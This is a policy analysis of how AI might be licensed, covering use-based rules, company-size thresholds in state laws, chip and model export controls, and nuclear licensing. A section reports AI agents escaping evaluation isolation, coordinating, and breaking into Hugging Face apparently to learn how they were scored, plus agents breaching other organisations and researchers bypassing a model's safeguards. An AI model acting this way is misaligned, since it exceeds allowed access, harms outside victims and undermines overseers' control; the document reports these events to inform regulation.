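Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the think tank CEPA, writes that governments regulated particular applications of steam once their dangers appeared, rather than steam itself. Railway safety rules remained relevant when diesel and electric engines replaced steam. This approach also lets developers experiment with the general technology, since nobody needs permission until a product has a risky purpose.

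Williamson would go further than the AI Act and, like Turk, prefers rules that apply whatever the technology. He thinks the Act could increase risk. If a law puts duties on AI that screens patients but not on tired humans who do the same work, hospitals may keep relying on the humans even if the AI is safer.

The steam comparison supports his argument less than it seems to, because legislators did eventually regulate the boiler itself. Massachusetts introduced rules for steam boilers in 1907, two years after one exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton and killed 58 people. A boiler can explode whatever the factory makes, and a model that can plan and carry out cyberattacks may likewise be dangerous whatever its intended use. A rule about uses is a poor defence against deliberate misuse of such a model, because criminals won't disclose what they plan to do with it.

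### The break-in at Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during an evaluation of their hacking ability (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026). METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

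No customer was involved, and OpenAI had not assigned the agents to attack Hugging Face. None of the three use-based systems described above seems to cover this case. The FDA had no medical device to examine. China's Measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public. The AI Act similarly excludes most pre-market testing of systems and models, but not testing in real-world conditions. A licence required before release would have come too late, because the harm happened while OpenAI was still testing what the agents could do.

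It was not the only such case. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

Defenders of use-based rules can reply that existing law is enough, as AEI argues about AI law in general. Hacking, for example, is already illegal, and a victim can sue.

Criminal law is the weaker part of this reply. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation. An AI agent cannot be a defendant, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that OpenAI's staff intended an attack they discovered only afterwards. The statute also lets victims sue, but not for negligently designed software.

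That leaves ordinary negligence, which is more promising. Hugging Face could argue that a careful company would not have let its agents reach the internet. Hugging Face is an identifiable victim, and OpenAI could afford to pay. A parliament could also make developers strictly liable for break-ins by their agents, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. This would give every developer a reason to contain its tests without requiring officials to approve them.

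But a victim can sue only if somebody traces the attack. Here OpenAI identified its own agents and published a report. A less forthcoming company might not, and a small victim might never learn whose agents had been in its systems. Hugging Face might win compensation under general law, but a developer that expects to go undetected has less reason to prevent such attacks.

A development licence could have prevented the attack only if it had set conditions on containment and someone competent had tested them. OpenAI believed that the agents were isolated, and an inspector might have believed it too.

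Use-based rules could also cover some testing. For example, a manufacturer generally needs FDA approval before trying a device on people if it poses a significant risk to patients. A parliament could likewise treat an evaluation of autonomous hacking as a risky use and require permission for it. The European Commission probably could not add such evaluations to Annex III by itself, because they do not fit easily into any of the annex's eight areas. The parliament would also need a threshold of compute or capability, so that students testing small models on security exercises would not need permission.

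## Covering companies by size and spending

A law can also cover companies instead of models or uses. If it covers every company that spends more than a set amount on AI development, its duties can apply to all of the company's AI work, including tests that customers never see. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, makes the main argument for this "entity-based" approach. California, New York and Illinois have adopted part of the idea by combining a compute threshold with a revenue threshold.

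### Why the developer and not the model

In the US, each new drug needs its own approval, whereas many rules for banks and insurers depend on the size of the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to how the risk arises. Once a pill has left the factory, the manufacturer's later actions don't usually make it more dangerous, but a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. They think frontier AI is more like banking, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them.

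Some risks come from how a developer operates rather than from any particular model. A developer might let a foreign government steal an unpublished training method, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee responsible for preventing such failures. Other risks come from combinations of models. In one of the paper's examples, a company's most powerful model can act on its own but wasn't trained on dangerous biological data, while a much weaker model was. A regulator might not worry about either model alone but could worry about the two together. A company might also run hundreds of small models in parallel, each trained with too little compute to meet a threshold.

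A model-based law also has to define a new model, which is hard when developers constantly fine-tune and combine old ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it has found in the systems it is training, storing or running, and report big decisions in between. The law would then not need to define when a model counts as new.

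They reject capability thresholds partly because these would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. They also think use-based rules can burden far more people. Under HB 1709, a Texas bill from 2025, a business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

### The billion-dollar test

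Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a statute. It would cover any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Because it counts planned spending, the law could apply before a training run begins, as a compute threshold can.

The $1 billion figure is only an illustration. A legislature could count only spending on compute, or cover only companies that meet two criteria at once. It could also cover any company that trains a certain kind of model, and then regulate everything that company does. For example, a company that trained one model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP could face rules on its security, staffing and internal use of AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this a sensible intermediate step, though it would keep some of the weaknesses of a compute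 threshold.

A spending test is attractive partly because companies already keep accounts, and outside auditors check those of listed companies. But the audited total for research doesn't separate spending on language models from spending on phones or cars, and some leading developers have been private companies. A regulator would still need rules on what spending counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise compute thresholds for leaving it unclear whether to count failed training runs or the cost of generating artificial training data, and a spending test raises similar questions. The answers matter less if most companies are far above or far below the threshold.

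The paper doesn't settle what covered companies should have to do. The options it describes range from publishing information to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear power plants, which need operating licences and face continuous inspection. Licensing companies could therefore fit the proposal, but the paper doesn't endorse it. The paper excludes narrow AI systems and presents its conclusions as exploratory.

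### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share two definitions. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The definitions are in SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315.

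The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 replaced the spending thresholds with California's revenue threshold.

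The table shows the main duties. The California entries draw on Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025) and ZwillGen (2025).

| Law | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (from January 2026) | Publishes a transparency report with each new model, reports serious incidents within 15 days, and may not punish whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and update it yearly, publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, and report such assessments to the state |
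| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publishes a transparency report and reports serious incidents within 72 hours | Publish a framework and risk summaries, normally report every three months on risks from internal use, file a disclosure statement every two years, and share the cost of supervision |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Has the same two duties as in New York | Have similar duties to those in New York, with a yearly disclosure statement, a framework from 2028 and a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

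For the larger companies, these laws are mainly management-based. Each developer defines its own thresholds for dangerous abilities, describes how it will respond to them, and can be penalized for not following its own framework. In Illinois, the auditor checks whether the developer complied with these requirements, not whether its models are safe. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither of the other two states requires an audit. It also finds no whistleblower provisions in New York's RAISE Act, although Sexton's memo reports some.

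New York and Illinois come close to requiring a licence. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. But New York's rule is a registration duty, because the act lists names, addresses, owners and contacts as the statement's contents and gives officials no procedure for refusing a developer they consider unsafe. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. A year of daily penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company in the category.

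Smaller frontier developers face even less pressure. New York's larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large developers. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed version of SB 315 has the same restriction. A start-up that hid a serious incident would break New York law, but the act itself would impose no penalty on it.

The state laws also lack much of what Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted from covering companies. A developer's framework has to cover only its *frontier models*, which are still those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a large developer trained a better model with half that compute, the framework would not have to cover it. The duty to report incidents is also narrow, applying to deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and to some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A break-in like the one at Hugging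 Face, which injured nobody as far as is known, might not have to be reported even if it happened at a company the law covers.

### Four companies under two tests

Suppose a supermarket chain trains a modest language model to answer customers' questions, and a small laboratory builds a model that matches the world's best at finding software flaws. The table adds two more companies, and all the figures are invented.

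| Company | Revenue | Yearly spending on AI research | Largest model (FLOP) | The three state laws | $1 billion spending test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket chain | $40 billion | $30 million | 2 × 10²⁴ | Not covered | Not covered |
| Small laboratory | $20 million | $90 million | 4 × 10²⁵ | Not covered | Not covered |
| Device maker | $8 billion | $1.4 billion | 6 × 10²⁵ | Not covered | Covered |
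| Well-funded start-up | $20 million | $1.5 billion | 2 × 10²⁶ | Lighter duties only | Covered |

Both tests correctly leave out the supermarket chain. Its revenue is 80 times the states' threshold, but revenue matters only for companies that have met the compute threshold. A test based on revenue alone would cover the chain. In their report for California, Bommasani and colleagues advise against generic measures of company size because these can bring in huge firms that are only exploring AI. Such measures can also miss leading AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which may count as fairly small by number of employees.

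Tests based on company size and spending both miss the small laboratory, which is the more worrying case. Under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute, its model would at least be presumed to pose a systemic risk. The laboratory could also have built on someone else's work, for example by distilling a larger model.

The tests give different results for the other two companies. The device maker spends heavily on many medium-sized models, so only the spending test covers it. The start-up is spending investors' money on frontier training but has hardly anything to sell yet. Under the state laws, it would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or, in Illinois, an audit. New York's original compute-spending test would probably have put it in the stricter category.

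### Objections and replies

As the small laboratory illustrates, a law covering only the biggest spenders will miss many dangerous models if dangerous abilities become cheap to develop. Ball and Ramakrishnan largely accept this objection. Bommasani and colleagues cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as evidence that small organisations can already develop influential and potentially risky models. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the leading developers would still need their own rules, because the most advanced systems will pose risks that cheaper ones do not. They admit they have no very good answer for the cheaper models. They consider strict controls on who may possess powerful models, but worry about personal liberty and doubt that such controls would work without close international cooperation. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, partly by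 using frontier AI.

That reply justifies covering large developers but not exempting small ones. A licensing law meant to keep weapons knowledge from criminals would still need a way to cover small laboratories.

The objection about start-ups applies more to revenue than to spending. A revenue threshold is a reasonable way to protect companies that can't afford compliance staff. Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing thresholds that match the aim of the law, and mention revenue as suitable for sparing start-ups. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because having few customers doesn't make a developer's model safer. A revenue threshold also takes effect late, since a company that passed $500 million in February 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

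Companies might try to avoid either kind of threshold by splitting up. Three subsidiaries that each spent $400 million on AI research would all be under the $1 billion threshold, although together they would spend $1.2 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts and regulators already combine related companies in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and expect evasion to be obvious because there are so few frontier developers. The state laws add up the revenue of all companies under common control. If the supermarket chain bought the start-up, the start-up would therefore become a large frontier developer. If the chain bought a minority stake without gaining control, only the start-up's own revenue would count, however much the chain invested.

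Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are harder to regulate. Suppose a large company publishes a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and a group of five people uses another 10²² to remove its safeguards. The modified model is above the compute threshold in California and New York, because both states count the original training as well as later changes. But both define a frontier developer as someone who has *used*, or intends to use, that much compute. The group has not, so it seems to fall outside both laws, and a spending test would not cover it either. The law can still impose duties on the original company before it publishes the model, such as testing how easily others could remove the safeguards.

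Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, criticises the states' shared definition for similar reasons. She notes that New York's amendments also removed the RAISE Act's coverage of distilled models. She would prefer a capability-based federal definition that officials update regularly. Such a definition would be more likely to cover the small laboratory, if someone tested its model, but it would bring back the measurement problems of capability thresholds.

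### Whether spending is more neutral and lasts longer

A spending test depends less on how models are trained than a compute test does. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, would almost certainly have been below California's proposed threshold of 10²⁶ operations, although it outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding. A test based on OpenAI's total research spending would not have needed to change to account for this model.

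A spending test is not completely technology-neutral, because the law has to define which spending counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition mentions "deep neural networks or comparable machine learning architectures" and large, diverse sets of training data. A company with a very different approach could argue that its research was outside the definition. The test also favours cheap methods over expensive ones, as a compute threshold does.

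A spending test meant to cover the leading developers should last longer than a compute threshold, since the companies at the frontier change less often than their models do. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten such firms in the United States. More companies will pass $1 billion if investment keeps growing, but legislators can raise that figure without settling a technical dispute about algorithms. The FRONTIER Act in Congress also sorts developers partly by spending.

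If the aim is to control a particular dangerous ability, a spending test may become outdated just as quickly. Suppose a company needs $1 billion of compute to give a model that ability in 2026. If the compute required falls by a factor of three each year and chip prices stay the same, a newcomer could do it for about $37 million in 2029. Cheaper chips would lower the cost further. The newcomer would be far below the spending threshold that still covered the original developer.

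The state laws get little of the extra durability because a company's revenue matters only if it passes the compute threshold. California reviews its definitions every year, but until legislators change them, a company with $50 billion in revenue could stay outside all three laws by building its best models with less than 10²⁶ operations. A law that covered companies passing either a compute test or a spending test would close that gap. It would also cover the device maker, whose models might be harmless, and would still miss the small laboratory.

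## Licences for chips, cloud computing and exported models

Companies in the United States don't need a general licence to train a frontier model, but their chip suppliers often need an export licence to ship hardware abroad. Under US export law, a company must get permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, before it sends certain goods, software or technology to certain countries or customers. BIS decides which chips need a licence mainly from the numbers on their specification sheets, so its rules on which chips are covered are very technology-specific. Officials have used numerical thresholds for computers for decades and have had to revise them repeatedly.

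### Computer thresholds from 1996 to 2006

In the 1990s the US rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Exporters calculated the figure from a machine's design, without running it. From January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers, with close allies in the first and embargoed states in the fourth. Most of the arguments were about Tier 3, a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. The table gives the speeds above which exporting a computer to a Tier 3 buyer required an individual licence.

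| Announced | Civilian buyer (MTOPS) | Military buyer (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The threshold for military buyers rose 95-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every eleven months, but ordinary computers kept catching up with it. Apple joked about this in a 1999 television advertisement that showed tanks surrounding its new desktop computer because it was fast enough to fall under export controls.

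The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, criticised the system several times. In 1998 it found that the 1996 thresholds relied on a Stanford University study that lacked evidence for its claim that fast computers were too widely available to control. It also found that the government had not analysed what countries of concern could do with the machines. In December 2000 GAO published *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective*. One reason was that, when the limit was 28,000 MTOPS, a buyer could order ten machines of 20,000 each without a licence and cluster them. In 2002 GAO concluded that the government had not properly justified the increase to 190,000 either. It objected mainly that the government had raised the limits without working out which military uses each increase would permit.

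In April 2006, Commerce replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which counted only calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits and gave more weight to processors of the kind used in supercomputers. The licence threshold became 0.75 weighted teraflops. The measure suited scientific simulation, but AI developers mostly train models with shorter numbers, so officials needed another unit when they wanted to control AI chips in 2022.

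### Scoring a chip

That unit is total processing performance (TPP). It multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* works through the calculation for Nvidia's H200, which performs 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

TPP = 989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832

The score is the chip's operation rate multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The chip can do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about the same in both formats, and a manufacturer can't lower it just by quoting a different one.

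Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. The H200's silicon measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. Under the rules in force since late 2023, a data-centre chip is in the most tightly controlled group if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The H200 meets both conditions.

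The density test addresses the problem GAO found with clusters. Suppose Nvidia cut the H200 into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of about 3,958, which is under 4,800, and a customer could buy four times as many. But each chip would still have a density of 19.4, so it would need a licence.

### Chips redesigned for China

The first version of the rule, in October 2022, had no density test. It covered chips that had both a processing score equivalent to a TPP of at least 4,800 and the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Regulators included the second condition, the interconnect limit, because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to each other. But the rule didn't cover a chip that fell below either threshold, so Nvidia made the A800, an A100 with the connection slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second,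 and the H800, a similar version of the H100.

| Chip | Interconnect (GB/s) | TPP | Density | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Not covered | Covered |
| H800 | 400 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Not covered | Not covered |

The slower connection hindered training less than officials had hoped, because engineers can reduce how much the chips need to communicate. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. BIS had already dropped the interconnect limit and added the density test in October 2023, so slowing the connection was no longer enough to avoid the licence requirement.

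Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay under the new rule's thresholds. A second, weaker tier of the 2023 controls starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The H20 falls just short of both thresholds. But it has unusually fast memory, which helps a chip run trained models and which the thresholds did not cover. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to export the H20, or any chip matching its memory or interconnect speed, to China.

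A manufacturer that knows the exact limit will build up to it, which is legal. An exact limit also lets exporters know what is allowed before they design a chip. A neutral rule, such as a ban on exporting chips "useful for training dangerous models", would have been harder to design around, but Nvidia could not have known whether the H20 complied until BIS told it.

### From worldwide caps to sales in China

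In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the most ambitious version of the licensing system. The rule, which never took effect, would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere and capped what most countries could buy. For countries that were neither close allies nor under an arms embargo, the general cap would have been 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) each through 2027, or about 50,000 chips like the H200.

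The rule would also have required companies to get a licence to export the weights (the parameters) of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies based in allied countries. BIS exempted models whose weights anyone could already download, as well as closed models less powerful than the most powerful of these open models. The threshold for needing a licence would therefore have risen as open models improved, without anyone having to predict how fast.

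BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, no company has had to seek a licence under the rule's provision on model weights.

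The Trump administration then relaxed the controls on China. On 8 December 2025, according to JD Supra, the president announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 there in return for a 25% fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second still need a licence for China, but BIS now decides case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse. The H200 is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,800 by Introl's figures, only just qualifies.

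An applicant must also show that:

- the chip was already on sale in the United States
- US customers will not wait longer because of the exports
- shipments to China and Macau will stay at or below half of those to US customers
- an independent US laboratory has tested a sample from each shipment
- the buyer will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.

If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to US customers, for example, it could send up to 300,000 to China. Much of this list protects the supply for American buyers, which has little to do with whether a particular Chinese customer is dangerous. The fee is a separate 25% tariff on covered chips imported into the US for customers elsewhere (Mayer Brown, 2026). It applies to these exports because the chips have to enter the US for testing.

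Commerce used its new discretion to approve nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, according to licensing records cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Tencent accounted for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000, and the Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. No chips had been delivered by that date, and Nvidia later said it had stopped H200 shipments to China. The specifications determined only which applications officials would consider, so the policy depended on how officials judged the buyers.

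### The chip provisions in the defence bill

Congress may take some of that discretion away. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports that the AI OVERWATCH Act, as it stood in January, would have required export licences for certain chips going to "countries of concern". Congress would have had to be notified before a licence was approved, as with major arms sales. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill.

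By late November, legislators were circulating revised wording for the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China, whereas Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports a block of at least 18 months on chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation after the H200. A ban tied to one generation of chips, as in Eastland's account, is likely to need revision within a few years. On 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include the act, along with two others, but the defence bill had not yet passed.

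The Chip Security Act, one of the other two measures, is more technology-neutral. Eastland reports that it would have Commerce require exported AI chips to carry "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" that can prevent diversion to countries such as China. The bill specifies the purpose and leaves companies some choice of method. Nvidia and other companies had objected that tracking was untested and might be infeasible. Shortly before the hearing on 3 December, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud customers abroad to install its software for locating chips. The third measure, the MATCH Act, covers chipmaking machines.

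### Checking who rents the chips

A foreign developer does not need to import a chip to use it. Suppose that a laboratory in Shanghai rents 10,000 H200s in a Malaysian data centre for 60 days and gets 40% of their peak speed. It can perform about

10,000 × (9.895 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (5.18 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations

That is twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and no chip has crossed the Chinese border. According to Mayer Brown, the industry has relied on three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, for the view that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give BIS explicit power over remote access to controlled items.

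Governments could require cloud companies to identify their customers, as banks do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes applying such checks only to customers using compute above a frontier threshold, so that small users would be unaffected. The government could then block particular customers without banning exports to whole countries.

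A provider can count chip-hours without reading a customer's code, but it may not know what the customer used them for. The laboratory in the example would use 14.4 million chip-hours. If it divided them equally among three providers, each would supply only enough for about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU threshold. Splitting one training run among distant data centres is technically difficult, but using a shell company with three accounts at the same provider would be easier. Customer checks work best if providers share records and find out who owns their customers.

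Governments can also regulate data centres. President Biden's revoked Executive Order 14110 required reports on clusters with fast networking and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster would need about 101,000 H200s to reach that capacity at 16-bit precision but only about half as many at 8-bit precision, so whether it must be reported depends on which number format the authority counts. The Diffusion Rule came closer to a licence for data-centre operators. Approved companies could have built abroad without a separate licence for each shipment, as long as they met security conditions and kept most of their computing power in the US and allied countries.

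Newer rules make customer checks a condition of the export licence. Under the January 2026 policy, an applicant must list any remote users who are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent companies are located there. On 16 November, according to Lau and colleagues, Commerce issued an interim rule on Chinese developers' use of restricted chips in overseas data centres, and the revised AI OVERWATCH Act also covers remote access.

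The Megaspeed case suggests why legislators want more than written assurances. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Commerce added it to the Entity List, an export blacklist, only on 23 November 2026, after months of investigation and a public scandal.

### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government used an export licence to control finished AI models. Anthropic had released two on 9 June, built on the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

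Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, the letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model. This included "deemed exports", in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence to give access to a Canadian engineer working in its office on a temporary visa.

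Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would have to disable both models for everyone, although the letter did not order it to cut off Americans. The company later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

#### Legal basis

According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick cited two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the export control statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular item because of an unacceptable risk that a foreign military-intelligence service will get it. BIS can send this "is informed" letter, which applies to the company that receives it, without first publishing a general rule.

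The second power is technology-neutral because it can cover any item subject to the regulations, depending on who might use the item and for what. But it concerns military intelligence in specified countries, including China and Russia, while Lutnick's order applied to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users send a question and receive an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. The export regulations exclude object code (the form of a program that a computer runs) from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The government could reply that users can similarly copy some of a model's abilities by distillation. The essay finds this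 unconvincing because BIS has previously said that potential access to a technology is not a release.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the order exceeded the government's powers. Four members of Congress from both parties had already asked the Commerce Department whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires for identifying an emerging technology, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

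#### Reasons for the order

Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code.

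Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave Commerce's fullest explanation at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce, had done the evaluation, and confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the bypass, but it described its tests, whereas Commerce did not publish its evaluation.

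#### How it ended

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he reserved the right to change the list at any time, and that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. He lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, though Mythos 5 remained limited to approved partners.

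Anthropic emphasises that it trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to fix the problem. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Lutnick's letter, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), put more weight on Anthropic's promises to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that BIS had also updated its evaluation of diversion risk. The two explanations are compatible, but neither gives a score or risk level that another developer could aim for.

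Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) quotes the letter's last paragraph, in which Commerce reserves the right to reimpose the licence if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The law firm notes that the letter sets no criteria for this and no procedure for a hearing or appeal. It adds that President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary testing before release, expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. Kessler told the House hearing that developers who did not follow that voluntary path now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

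For 18 days, two frontier models needed a licence. The coverage test named the models, and there was no published safety standard. Anthropic could not have known before 12 June that Fable 5 would need a licence. The chip rules have the opposite weakness, since Nvidia could calculate exactly what it was allowed to sell and design the A800 accordingly.

Mayer Brown suggests a middle course: BIS could identify the technical parameters that worry it and publish them in a temporary category of its control list. Developers would then know which models needed a licence, although BIS would have to choose a measure and keep it current. Anthropic does not object to the power in principle. On the day of the order, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

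## Licensing by results in nuclear power and building

A licensing law must specify both who needs a licence and what an applicant must show. Regulators of nuclear reactors and housing have tried performance-based safety standards. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted such rules for reactors in March 2026, as Part 53 of its regulations. New Zealand introduced a performance-based building code in the early 1990s, and tens of thousands of homes built afterwards leaked and rotted.

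### Rules written for water-cooled reactors

The commercial power reactors now running in the US are light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the metal tubes of uranium fuel and slows the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. The NRC licensed these plants under two older sets of rules. Part 50 requires a construction permit and then an operating licence, while Part 52 combines the two. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) describes both as largely tailored to large light-water plants.

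NRC's *10 CFR 50 App A* requires important equipment to withstand a "loss-of-coolant accident" and to be protected from "pipe whipping", in which a broken high-pressure pipe thrashes about. These requirements make sense for a plant full of hot water under great pressure. A molten-salt reactor can run at close to atmospheric pressure, with its fuel dissolved in the salt. Its designers have less reason to worry about pipe whipping and more reason to worry about corrosion.

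Developers of such designs could still use Parts 50 and 52, but when a requirement did not fit their reactor, they had to persuade NRC to interpret it differently or apply for an exemption. An exemption must be lawful, pose no undue risk to the public and be consistent with national security. The applicant must also cite special circumstances, for example that the requirement would not serve its purpose in this case. Part 53 keeps a similar exemption clause, but applicants should need it less often.

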